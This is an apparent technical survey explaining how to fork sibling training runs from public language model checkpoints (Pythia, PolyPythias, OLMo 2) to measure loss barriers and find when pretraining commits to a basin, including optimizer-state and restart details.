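# Forking sibling runs from public language model checkpoints to find when pretraining commits to a basin

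## Basins, loss barriers and the forking experiment

A sibling-run experiment tests how early in training a neural network's outcome becomes fixed. A researcher takes a copy of the network from partway through training, continues from that copy two or more times with some small difference, such as a new order for the remaining data, and compares the finished networks. Each finished network is a long list of numbers, so the researcher can average two of them number by number, in any proportion, and run each mixture as a network. If all the mixtures perform about as well as the two originals, both continuations ended in the same region of good solutions. If the mixtures in the middle perform much worse, the continuations ended in separate regions, so the region was still subject to chance when the copy was saved. Repeating the test from earlier and later copies shows roughly when the region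 became fixed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, calls this a forked-run experiment and treats it as one of the basic ways to analyse a training run. The best-documented results come from image classifiers, most of them several years old and much smaller than current language models. The experiment is also possible on language models, because some developers have released models along with copies saved throughout training, notably the Pythia and PolyPythias suites from EleutherAI and its collaborators and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding curve for Pythia or OLMo.

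### Pretraining and checkpoints

A language model is a function with a fixed form and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a program starts with random weights and adjusts them using a large body of general text. At each step, the program takes a batch of text, scores the model's predictions, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction each weight should move to improve the score. An algorithm called the optimizer then moves all the weights a little.

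The score is the loss, and lower is better. A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2.81 nats means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 6%.

The data order, or the order in which batches arrive, usually comes from a random shuffle. With a different shuffle, each gradient comes from different text, so the weights follow a slightly different path from the first step. The learning rate affects how far they move per step. Developers rarely hold it constant, and commonly raise it over a short warmup and then lower it according to a schedule that ends with annealing, when it falls towards zero. The schedule matters for forking because the noise in each batch can push the weights a long way when the learning rate is high, but they settle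 close to where they already are when it is low.

Most optimizers for language models also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. The next training step depends on this optimizer state, so a restart without it does not continue quite the same run, although the finished model does not need it to produce text. A checkpoint is a file that stores the weights at a given step. Releases differ in whether their checkpoints also store the optimizer state and the position in the data.

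The original run is the *parent run*, and its continuations are *sibling runs*. The *fork point* is the step of the checkpoint from which siblings start, or that step as a fraction of the whole run. *Training noise* is everything that varies between runs with the same settings: data order, other random draws, and small rounding differences in the hardware.

### Weight space and the loss barrier

A model with two weights can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight as the horizontal coordinate and the other as the vertical. A model with 70 million weights is a point in a space of 70 million dimensions. Distances and straight lines in that space follow the same arithmetic as on paper, though nobody can picture it. Adding the loss at each point as a height gives a loss landscape, in which training follows a jittery path from high ground to low.

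To interpolate between two models is to walk along the straight line between their points. If some weight is 0.30 in the first model and 0.50 in the second, it is 0.35 a quarter of the way along and 0.40 at the midpoint, and the same goes for every other weight. Any point on the line is a complete network that one can load and test, although no training run ever produced it. There is no general reason why it should work. Weights do their job in combination, and half of one working combination added to half of another may be no working combination at all. (Two networks that compute exactly the same function with their internal units in a different order can fail this way.)

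The standard measure of how badly the mixtures do is the barrier that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*: the peak along the line minus the mean of the two ends. They measured it in classification error, the share of images that a network labels wrongly. Later works such as *Model Merging* (2026) and *BUMP* (2026) write the same quantity in terms of loss, which suits language models better. For two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and a loss function $L$, the loss barrier is

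$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_B\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the proportion of the second network in the mixture. Suppose two siblings finish with losses of 2.80 and 2.82 nats, and the worst mixture of the two has a loss of 2.95 nats. The siblings' mean loss is 2.81 nats, so the barrier is 0.14 nats. The worst mixture typically gives the right token a probability of about 5.2%, compared with about 6% for the siblings.

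Both 2026 definitions also require the two ends to have about the same loss. This matters because the ends count as points on the line, so the barrier is always at least half the gap between their losses. Siblings at 2.80 and 3.00 nats would show a barrier of at least 0.10 even if the loss rose steadily from one to the other. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) avoids this by subtracting a baseline that slopes from one end's loss to the other's, instead of the mean. For the siblings at 2.80 and 2.82, the choice of baseline changes the barrier by at most 0.01.

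### Basin, linear mode connectivity and commitment point

Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* when the loss barrier between them is about zero. ("Mode" is an older word for a solution that training finds.) Linear connectivity is a much stricter condition than connectivity by a curved path. Before 2020, several groups had already found that curved paths of roughly constant loss join image classifiers trained from separate random starts, but loss typically rises along the straight line between the same networks. A curved path therefore shows very little about whether two runs reached the same place, and Frankle and colleagues expected one to exist between any two of the networks they studied.

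Here, a *basin* is a region of low loss whose networks are linearly connected, which is narrower than the usual image of a bowl. The definition is somewhat circular, because the barrier test defines "same basin" and there is no independent fact to check its result against. The test also applies only to pairs. In an L-shaped valley, straight lines along the floor join the corner to both tips, but the line between the tips crosses the hill. With three siblings, it is therefore safer to test all three pairs than to test two and infer the third.

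The *commitment point* is the earliest fork point from which siblings end linearly connected. *Model Merging* similarly describes the forking test as a way to find when a training trajectory "commits" to a linearly connected minimum. The number is meaningless unless the kind of noise, the length of training and the threshold are stated, so it does not simply mark an event inside the parent run.

Noise comes first because a single tiny perturbation and a different order for all the remaining data disturb training by different amounts. Siblings forked from the same checkpoint may stay in the same basin under one kind of noise but not the other.

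The length of training after the fork matters because siblings need time to separate. Siblings forked at the last step are the same network, so they are trivially connected. Those forked shortly before it have had few steps to separate, usually at a low learning rate.

Barriers tend to shrink gradually as the fork moves later, so the commitment point depends on the threshold below which a barrier counts as zero. Suppose that forks at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of a run gave barriers of 0.60, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.01 nats (again invented). The commitment point would be 5% of the run with a threshold of 0.2 nats, 10% with 0.05 and 20% with 0.02. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for language models, so the full curve of barrier against fork point is more informative than a single commitment point.

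### The original experiment

Frankle and colleagues called their procedure instability analysis. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the family of training methods described above, is noisy because each step uses a random batch, and for image classifiers the noise also includes random alterations to the training images. They wanted to know whether different samples of this noise lead a network to the same linearly connected minimum. The steps are short:

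1. Start a network from random weights and train it for $k$ steps. Call the result $W_k$. With $k=0$ it is just the random starting point.
2. Copy $W_k$, and train each copy to the final step $T$ with its own sample of noise.
3. Mix the two finished networks in 30 evenly spaced proportions and measure the classification error of each mixture.
4. Subtract the mean error of the two finished networks from the highest error on the line.
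5. Repeat for other values of $k$.

For each network, they averaged over nine combinations of three random initializations with three data orders each. They counted a network as stable at step $k$ if the barrier was below 2%, which here means two percentage points of error. That margin allows for noise and matches the rises in error that earlier groups had found along their curved paths.

When the copies were forked at initialization, only the smallest network passed the test. This was LeNet, which has 266,000 weights and learns to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its error rose by less than a percentage point along the line between the finished copies. For every other network, the error along the line climbed to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights, trained with identical settings, and become good classifiers.

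The barrier on test images fell quickly in all cases as the fork moved later, and each network became stable well before the end of its run. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set in a thousand classes.

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization | 0% | – | 1.7% |
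| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

These shares are based on error on test images. Measuring error on training images gives the same results for the three smaller networks but not for the two large ones. ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point tested. The figure of "16% of training" for Inception-v3 therefore applies only to test images. People often omit this qualification when they cite the paper for the claim that networks commit early.

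The error columns suggest that the networks still had a good deal to learn when they became stable. ResNet-20 still misclassified a quarter of the test images, three times its final error rate, although its accuracy was much nearer to its final value than to chance. Distances in weight space also support this for the two CIFAR-10 networks, which at that point were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final weights. The ImageNet networks had already covered more than half the distance to their final weights.

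Stable siblings also ended far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between two finished siblings was more than half the distance the network travelled over all of training. For ResNet-50 it was about a quarter, and for Inception-v3 about half. A basin in this sense is large enough to hold two networks that far apart. The distance between siblings shrank smoothly as the fork moved later, with no visible change at the point where the barrier vanished, so measuring that distance alone would not reveal when stability set in.

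Frankle and colleagues also compared siblings at each epoch of training for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Siblings forked at initialization quickly developed a barrier. Siblings forked late enough to be stable at the end of training were generally stable at every earlier epoch too. If this held for language models, a test could use less compute by stopping the siblings early. The exception was some pruned versions of VGG-16, which developed a barrier soon after the fork but lost it before the end of training, so a barrier partway through does not guarantee one at the end.

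Pruning motivated the experiment, and the paper's other half concerns the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy when trained alone. At the extreme sparsities tested, such subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable in the sense above. They became stable no later than the full networks, and on ImageNet they did so much earlier, at epoch 5 instead of 18 for ResNet-50 and epoch 6 instead of 28 for Inception-v3. Removing weights, with the dataset and basic architecture unchanged, made the ImageNet networks commit at least three times earlier, which is a reason to distrust any universal figure for when networks commit.

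### The reset-schedule control

A sibling forked at step $k$ trains for only $T-k$ further steps, so a later fork means both a more mature checkpoint and less time for the siblings to drift apart. A barrier that falls with $k$ might therefore reflect only the shorter training, since short runs from a common start are already expected to stay close together.

To separate the two, Frankle and colleagues ran a second version in which every sibling trained for the full $T$ steps after its fork, with the learning-rate schedule reset to the beginning. Without the reset, the extra steps would come at the end of the schedule, where the learning rate is so low that the siblings could hardly move. With the reset, a late-forked sibling gets the same high learning rates, for the same number of steps, as one forked at initialization. The curves from the two versions were indistinguishable, so the shorter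 training time did not explain the result.

Giving each sibling a full-length run after the fork is a strong control, but they report it only for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. It mattered least for those networks, because a fork at 3% of training still leaves siblings 97% of the steps. ResNet-50 was stable from 20%, so its siblings lost a fifth of their steps, and nobody checked whether the control would move the onset. The control seems most worth repeating where the commitment point comes late, because shorter training is then a more plausible alternative explanation for the siblings' stability. It also takes the most extra compute there, since each sibling needs a full-length run instead of only the remaining steps.

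### Repetitions

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the experiment with what they called parent and child networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the error barrier between children fell close to zero for forks within the first two to five epochs. That agrees well with the earlier result, since 2,000 steps of 128 images are about five passes through CIFAR-10. When they trained parents and children at a constant learning rate over 200 epochs, the barrier disappeared even sooner, for forks at two to three epochs. The early transition can therefore appear without the standard recipe's sharp cuts in learning rate late in training, which could otherwise have explained the low barriers between siblings.

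Fort and colleagues also found that two children in the same basin still gave different answers on some test images. In the constant-rate runs, children that forked later agreed more closely, and this trend continued for forks made well after the barrier had disappeared. Frankle and colleagues had also counted disagreements, but found no relationship with stability for full, unpruned networks. The two results do not fully agree, perhaps partly because Fort and colleagues divide the raw disagreement by the disagreement expected from two classifiers with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes, while Frankle and colleagues use the raw count. In both papers, siblings can still diverge after the barrier between them has disappeared.

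*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a deeper network, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100 and again found that the loss along the line falls as the fork moves later. The basic finding therefore looks solid for image classifiers trained over many epochs.

### From image classifiers to language models

The motivation for asking this question about language models comes from a debate in AI safety about path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, they argue, a check made halfway through training (for whether a model answers honestly, say) is likely to remain valid for the finished model, and early interventions can have lasting effects, but two laboratories with nearly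 the same recipe may get importantly different models. If it is low, results are consistent between laboratories, but late training may undo whatever the early check found. They distinguish how well the half-trained model predicts the final one from how well another run with slightly different settings predicts it, and leave open whether the two trade off against each other. A sibling-run experiment is relevant to both because it varies how much training history two runs share and records when that shared history becomes enough to determine the basin. It would still have to be established whether the basin determines anything about behaviour, which is what Hebbar and Hubinger's definition concerns.

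Studies of language models have so far addressed this question by other methods. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk (2023) extrapolated from results on linear mode connectivity in smaller models to argue that fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, is probably path-dependent for the largest ones. Later studies measured the effects of earlier training directly. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters that spent the first half of training on a different kind of data ended with substantially higher loss on English. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that checkpoints matched for refusals, capability and instruction following after fine-tuning still diverged under identical further training. Both studies vary the content of the data,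 which is a much larger change than reshuffling it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the forking design. It finds that runs differ less when they branch later from one partly trained model, but it measures the spread in their predictions rather than a loss barrier.

The percentages from 2020 do not carry over directly to language models. ResNet-20 had gone through its whole training set about five times by the time it became stable, whereas a language model in pretraining is often trained on most of its text only once, so 3% of such a run covers only 3% of the data. The networks in the table differ more than tenfold in the share of training they needed, and those trained on larger datasets committed later. That trend could suggest a late commitment point for language models, while the falling spread between branched runs could suggest an early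 one. Both guesses are unreliable without the experiment.

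## What public checkpoints allow a researcher to restart

Forking a public language model means continuing somebody else's training run, usually on different hardware and sometimes years later. Some public checkpoints contain what is needed to take the next training step much as the parent run would have, while others contain only the weights.

How exact the restart has to be depends on which models are compared. If a researcher restarts two siblings in the same way, a flaw in the restart affects both, so the comparison between them is still fair, although it describes a slightly different run from the parent. Restarting only one sibling and using the parent's own finished model as the other halves the computing, but a flaw in the restart then becomes an extra difference between the two models and could add to the barrier.

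### What a faithful restart needs

The next step of a run depends on the weights, the optimizer state, the next batch of text, the learning rate, and the exact arithmetic the training code performs. Of these, public releases most often leave out the optimizer state.

Pythia and OLMo 2 both use versions of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

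$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

It then moves the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $t$ counts the steps since the averages started. Dividing by $1-\beta^t$ corrects for both averages starting at zero.

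If the optimizer state is missing, the averages start again at $t=1$. The corrected averages are then just $g$ and $g^2$, and dividing the first by the square root of the second gives $g/|g|$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Steps are much shorter in the middle of a run, because gradients from successive batches partly cancel in $m$ but not in $v$. For a weight whose gradients are pure noise, with $\beta_1=0.9$ as in OLMo 2 1B, the typical ratio is $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$, or about 0.23, so the first step after a reset is more than four times as long as a typical mid-run step. Gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients, does not help, because shrinking $g$ leaves $g/|g|$ unchanged.

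The excess step length fades over roughly the next twenty steps. But siblings trained on different text take these long steps in partly different directions, so a reset pushes them apart at the fork. This would tend to make the commitment point look later than it is. The arithmetic gives only the length of the first steps, so somebody would have to measure whether they are long enough to change a barrier. The effect is probably smaller for late forks, where the learning rate is low.

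A researcher who has only the weights could rebuild Adam's moving averages by training the model on about a hundred batches with the learning rate set to zero, then forking. The weights would not change, and both siblings would start with the same averages. A hundred batches is ample for $\beta_2=0.95$ (OLMo 2 1B's value), but $\beta_2=0.999$ would need a few thousand. This follows from how Adam works and is not a tested recipe.

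The other ingredients fail in more obvious ways:

- **Position in the data.** Without it, a restart may begin again with the first batch and train on text that the model has already read.
- **Schedule.** The learning rate usually depends on the step number and the planned length of the run. If the step counter goes back to zero by accident, a late fork gets the high rates from the start of training. For Pythia-160M at 90% of its run, the peak rate is about eight times the correct one. Frankle and colleagues reset the schedule on purpose, as a control, which is only informative next to siblings that keep the original schedule.
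- **Batch size.** A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, so siblings separate faster at the same learning rate. A researcher with few GPUs (the processors that do the training) can avoid this by splitting each batch into pieces and adding up the gradients before taking a step.
- **Precision.** Most training uses 16-bit numbers, which round heavily. Rounding errors enter every later step, so a restart on different hardware drifts away from the parent run even when everything else matches.
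- **Code version.** Published settings do not fully determine what a program does with them.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the last two from a restart of OLMo 2 1B. It compares two implementations of the same model on 1,121 documents, using identical weights. In 16-bit arithmetic, the average loss on a document typically differed by 0.0002 nats per token, and by 0.003 at most. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two implementations agreed exactly. The paper also reports that the official settings file specifies a strength of $10^{-5}$ for an auxiliary penalty in the loss, but the training code ignores this value and uses its default of $10^{-4}$. A training loop rewritten from the settings file would therefore apply a penalty ten times too weak.

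### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million parameters. Every run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), for a total of 300 billion tokens. Within each version of the data, all sizes train on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can fork several sizes at the same step from parents that have seen the same text.

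Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved at the random starting point, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. A thousand steps is 0.7% of the run, which would have been fine enough to locate the commitment points of the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues tested.

The spacing between checkpoints is more of a limitation early in training, when the models change fastest. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that linguistic information in the smaller Pythia models starts to build up around step 1,000 and nears its final level around step 10,000, a period with only ten checkpoints. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* partly addresses a similar problem with a new 160M run of 10,000 steps. It has checkpoints every 50 steps through a period when the model does worse than chance at completing a sentence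 with the right person's name. Performance is lowest at step 2,850, between two of the official checkpoints. If a commitment point seemed to fall in such a gap, a researcher could restart the parent run from the earlier checkpoint and save more often. This would take at most a thousand steps of training, but restarting requires the optimizer state.

Pythia's learning rate rises until about step 2,000 and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The peak is 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00012 for the two largest. Because the rate never decays close to zero, Pythia has no real annealing phase, and the weights of siblings forked late in a run keep changing up to the last step.

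Late forks are easier to interpret in the standard runs than in the deduplicated ones. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so a standard run ends before it has used all of them once. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, and its runs begin a second pass around step 99,000. Siblings forked after that point would mostly train on repeated text in a new order, which is a milder kind of noise than new text in a new order.

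A restart also has to use settings from the same Pythia release as its checkpoint, and early discussions of Pythia may describe a different run. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite and replaced the preliminary version's public files on 31 March 2023. In the preliminary version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used twice the current batch size, and the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero. They had also renamed the models in January 2023 to count more of the parameters, so the current 160M model is the old 125M.

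Pythia's checkpoints come in two formats on Hugging Face. Most people download the version for the Transformers library, which has only the weights. The other version was written during the run by GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, each of the 154 checkpoints in that format includes the optimizer state and the training settings. These files were not always public. EleutherAI's older instructions said that it did not serve them at scale because the optimizer states were large and it expected little demand. EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-6.9b-v1* (2023) is a similarly named repository for the 6.9B model. Each model has its own repository, so checking for the optimizer files at the chosen steps is worthwhile before planning a fork at any other size.

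GPT-NeoX complicates a restart by splitting the optimizer state across several files, one for each training process. The original runs used 32 GPUs for the models up to 410M and 64 for the 1B model, so a researcher using fewer may have to merge these files and split them again. Changes to the library also complicate a restart. Version 1.0 preserves the code from when EleutherAI trained Pythia, while version 2.0 relies on newer supporting software.

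The position in the data is easier to recover. Biderman and colleagues provide the tokenized text and a script that reconstructs the batch used at each step, so a researcher can list exactly which text the parent had trained on by the fork point and which text would have come next.

### PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, nine at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), so each size has ten runs including the original. The new runs use the standard version of the Pile and have the same settings, length and checkpoint steps as the original runs. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* describes optimizer states at all 154 steps for one of the new runs.

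PolyPythias is useful for forking mainly because it supplies ten parents of the same size. A commitment point found in a single parent could be peculiar to that run. By forking three or four parents, a researcher can see how much the curve of barrier against fork point varies between runs, though only at sizes up to 410M.

Each numbered seed changes both the random starting weights and the data order. Runs with different seeds are not siblings because they share no checkpoint, even at step 0.

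The data orders are public. EleutherAI's *pythia-410m-seed8* explains how to rebuild each seed's exact order from released index files. A researcher can make a sibling run by reshuffling the parent's remaining sequences, which changes the order without changing how much text is repeated. Continuing the parent with another seed's order would change both. Halfway through training, the parent has trained on about 45% of the Pile. Because each seed shuffles the same documents independently, the parent would already have trained on about 45% of the text in the second half of another seed's order.

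The sequences also differ between seeds. GPT-NeoX shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so another seed cuts the text in different places and puts different documents next to each other. This is why van der Wal and colleagues refer to different "batch composition" instead of different data order. So a fork that reshuffles finished sequences is a slightly smaller change than a new PolyPythias seed.

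Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended more than two standard deviations below the average accuracy for their size. Statistics of their weights, such as the spread of values within each layer, departed from the normal pattern long before their test scores fell. These runs are poor choices for a typical parent, since a barrier between their siblings might reflect the instability instead of an ordinary choice of basin. However, siblings forked before the jump, with new data orders, would show whether the trouble came from a particular stretch of text or was already present in the weights.

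### OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained OLMo 2 1B in two stages. The main stage covers 4 trillion tokens, more than thirteen times as many as a Pythia run, and ends at step 1,907,359. The second stage, which Ai2 calls mid-training, anneals the model on a further 50 billion tokens from a different mixture of text. Over its 23,852 steps, the learning rate falls linearly from about 0.000074 to zero. Each batch contains 2.1 million tokens, as in Pythia.

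Banaei and colleagues downloaded the last checkpoint of OLMo's main stage with its optimizer state and continued training from it. As with Pythia, the checkpoints come in two formats. The files in OLMo's own format include the optimizer state, and their weights exactly matched the Hugging Face version wherever the researchers compared the two.

That download is enough for a fork at the end of the main stage. Plotting the barrier against the fork point also requires earlier forks, and therefore optimizer states from earlier steps. Ai2 has released a separate, denser series of checkpoints from the start of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, and results for image classifiers suggest looking there first. Its later OLMo 3 models also come with intermediate checkpoints, but they have at least 7 billion parameters, which makes them less practical for a first experiment. Before choosing fork points in either,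 a researcher should check that the files at those steps include the optimizer state. If they don't, the researcher will have to rebuild the optimizer's averages.

| Release | Sizes | Length of run | Checkpoints | Optimizer state | Siblings already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 143,000 steps, 300B tokens | 154 per run | all 154 for the 1B model; check other sizes | see PolyPythias |
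| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 143,000 steps, 300B tokens | 154 per run | all 154 for 31M seed 7; check other runs | 160M runs with one initialization and different data orders |
| OLMo 2 1B, main stage | 1B | 1,907,359 steps, 4T tokens | intermediate and final, plus a dense early series | final checkpoint; check earlier ones | none |
| OLMo 2 1B, annealing | 1B | 23,852 steps, 50B tokens | every 1,000 steps | check | three runs with different data orders |

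### Siblings that already exist

Others have already trained sibling runs from two fork points. The first is step 0. At 160M parameters, PolyPythias includes three extra runs, data-seed1 to data-seed3. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed3* describes them as having a fixed initialization and varying only in data order, which makes them siblings forked before the first step. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists them among the public models, so measuring the barrier between them requires only downloads and evaluation.

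The original Pythia-160M should be a fourth sibling, which would raise the number of pairs from three to six. Identical weights at step 0 across all four runs would confirm this. According to EleutherAI's notes in its collection, three other runs, the weight-seed runs, keep the original's data order and change only the starting weights. They are not siblings, but they are a useful comparison. If the barrier between data-seed runs is as high as that between weight-seed runs, then sharing random starting weights does nothing to keep two runs in the same basin.

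Most of the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues forked at initialization ended with a large barrier, so a similar result would not be surprising here. A small barrier would be much more interesting, because it would mean that a 160M language model's basin is fixed before training begins, at least when only the data order changes.

The other ready-made fork point is the end of OLMo 2 1B's main stage. Ai2 ran the annealing stage three times from that checkpoint, with seeds 42, 666 and 42069 for the data order. The weights are available, since Banaei and colleagues used checkpoints from every thousandth step of the runs with seeds 42 and 42069, and compared the final weights of all three runs with Ai2's default download. The default matched none of them, nor the checkpoint they start from, so a researcher who downloads the model without naming a version won't get one of the siblings.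 Ai2 labels the runs "ingredients", in keeping with its practice of averaging annealing runs into one model.

These siblings differ in the order of their text and, slightly, in which text they read. The annealing data consists of 12,570,760 chunks of 4,096 tokens, and each run stops after 97.1% of its own shuffled list, so about 3% of the chunks that one run reads are missing from another. The resulting models are close enough in quality for a barrier test. On documents that neither model had trained on, the average difference in loss between seeds 42 and 42069 was 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents.

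The two sets cannot be joined into a curve because one comes from a 160M model at 0% of its run and the other from a 1B model after 98.8% of its tokens, when the learning rate is already low and decaying to zero. The OLMo runs are so short relative to the whole that finding no barrier would be expected, and would be little evidence of when the model committed. They are most useful for testing the measurement code on a case where the likely answer is known. Forking at any point between these two requires new training.

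### Continuing Pythia on altered text

Biderman and colleagues, who developed Pythia, restarted some of their own models to test how the pronouns in the training text affect gender stereotypes in the finished model. For four models trained on the deduplicated Pile (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B), they loaded a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, along with its optimizer state. They then trained on the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version covering the last 63 billion tokens.

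These forks start at about steps 133,000 and 113,000, which are 93% and 79% of the way through the run. The learning rate there works out to about 11% and 19% of its peak, so the changed text could affect the model only through fairly small updates.

Even so, all four models gave fewer stereotyped answers after the change on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with the stereotypical pronoun. The 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell, most clearly in the larger models, on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a less stereotyped version. Scores on a general test of predicting the last word of a passage barely changed.

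Biderman and colleagues kept the exact data order because earlier work had suggested that order alone can change a model's bias. If they had continued training on freshly shuffled text, they could not have attributed the difference in bias to the changed pronouns. They compared their retrained models with the original finished models, so the difference includes any effect of the restart itself. A second restart on unaltered text (the replay control) would measure that effect, though it would probably be small compared with a reversal like that of the 6.9B model.

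Each altered model and its original are siblings whose training text differs in content. The experiment did not measure a loss barrier between them. It shows that late Pythia checkpoints can be continued with their optimizer state and a controlled change to the data, but the people who ran it had trained the models and knew the code.

### Re-running OLMo 2's annealing stage

Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, working outside Ai2, did the same kind of thing and document it in much more detail. They were studying membership inference, which tries to tell from a finished model whether a particular document was in its training data. For this they needed two models whose training differed only in a known set of documents. They used Ai2's annealing run with seed 42 as one and trained the other from the same checkpoint.

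They loaded the weights and optimizer state, set the step counter and data position to zero for the new stage, and used Ai2's settings file with a specific version of the training code. They did not restore the random number generator states, but this did not affect the training steps because OLMo 2 does not use dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

Banaei and colleagues could recover OLMo's data order because the code that produces it is simple. It numbers all the chunks, shuffles the numbers once using the seed, and reads the next 512 in the shuffled list at each step, regardless of how many GPUs share the work. They computed this list for seed 42 and replaced 24,081 of the 12,212,224 chunks (0.197%) with their own documents, leaving the rest in their original positions.

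They then checked that the program had read what they intended. Before training, they compared all the inserted chunks and 20,000 randomly chosen original ones with the source files. The run was divided into five launches, and they repeated a smaller version of this check before each one. Afterwards, they confirmed that the order saved by the training program matched the one they had computed. The program's detailed logs survived only for the last 5,852 steps, but all 93,632 rows in them matched.

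The audit covers the data, but the arithmetic differed between the two runs. Ai2 used 256 GPUs with two sequences each. Banaei and colleagues kept the same batch size with 16 GPUs by giving each one 32 sequences in eight small groups. The runs also used different implementations of the attention calculation and of the loss, which should be mathematically equivalent but round differently.

This makes it hard to say how closely the restart followed the original. The new model assigned higher probability to documents that neither run had trained on, by an average of 0.024 nats per token for those matched with the inserted documents, far more than the 0.0001 between Ai2's own seeds 42 and 42069. By this measure, changing a fifth of a percent of the chunks, along with the hardware and some of the code, moved the model further than reshuffling all of the text did. The inserted text is a more likely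 cause than the hardware or code. About 90% of it came from arXiv papers, and the shift was largest for other arXiv papers, at 0.042 nats, compared with 0.007 to 0.011 for new pages from Wikipedia and StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues accept that the differences in execution may have contributed. Re-running seed 42 without any inserted documents would separate the two effects.

Most of this procedure carries over to a sibling-run experiment. Leaving out the inserted documents and choosing a new seed would produce a fourth annealing sibling. It would be safest to compare it with another sibling trained on the same machines, because a comparison with Ai2's three runs would also reflect differences in hardware and code. Forking during the main stage would take much more compute. Banaei and colleagues write that repeating the 4-trillion-token stage was beyond their computing budget, and a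 fork halfway through it would leave each sibling 2 trillion tokens to train on before annealing.

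## What is made to differ between sibling runs

Two siblings that start from the same checkpoint and train on the same text in the same order, on perfectly repeatable hardware, end as the same network. A researcher therefore has to vary something, and the commitment point depends on what varies. The main options are a new order for the remaining text, fresh text from the same source, one small change to the weights, and the rounding errors of the hardware. If siblings with different data orders end up with a barrier between them, data order could still determine the basin at the fork point, and if changing a single weight is enough to produce a barrier, almost any disturbance could.

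### Why data order carries most of the noise

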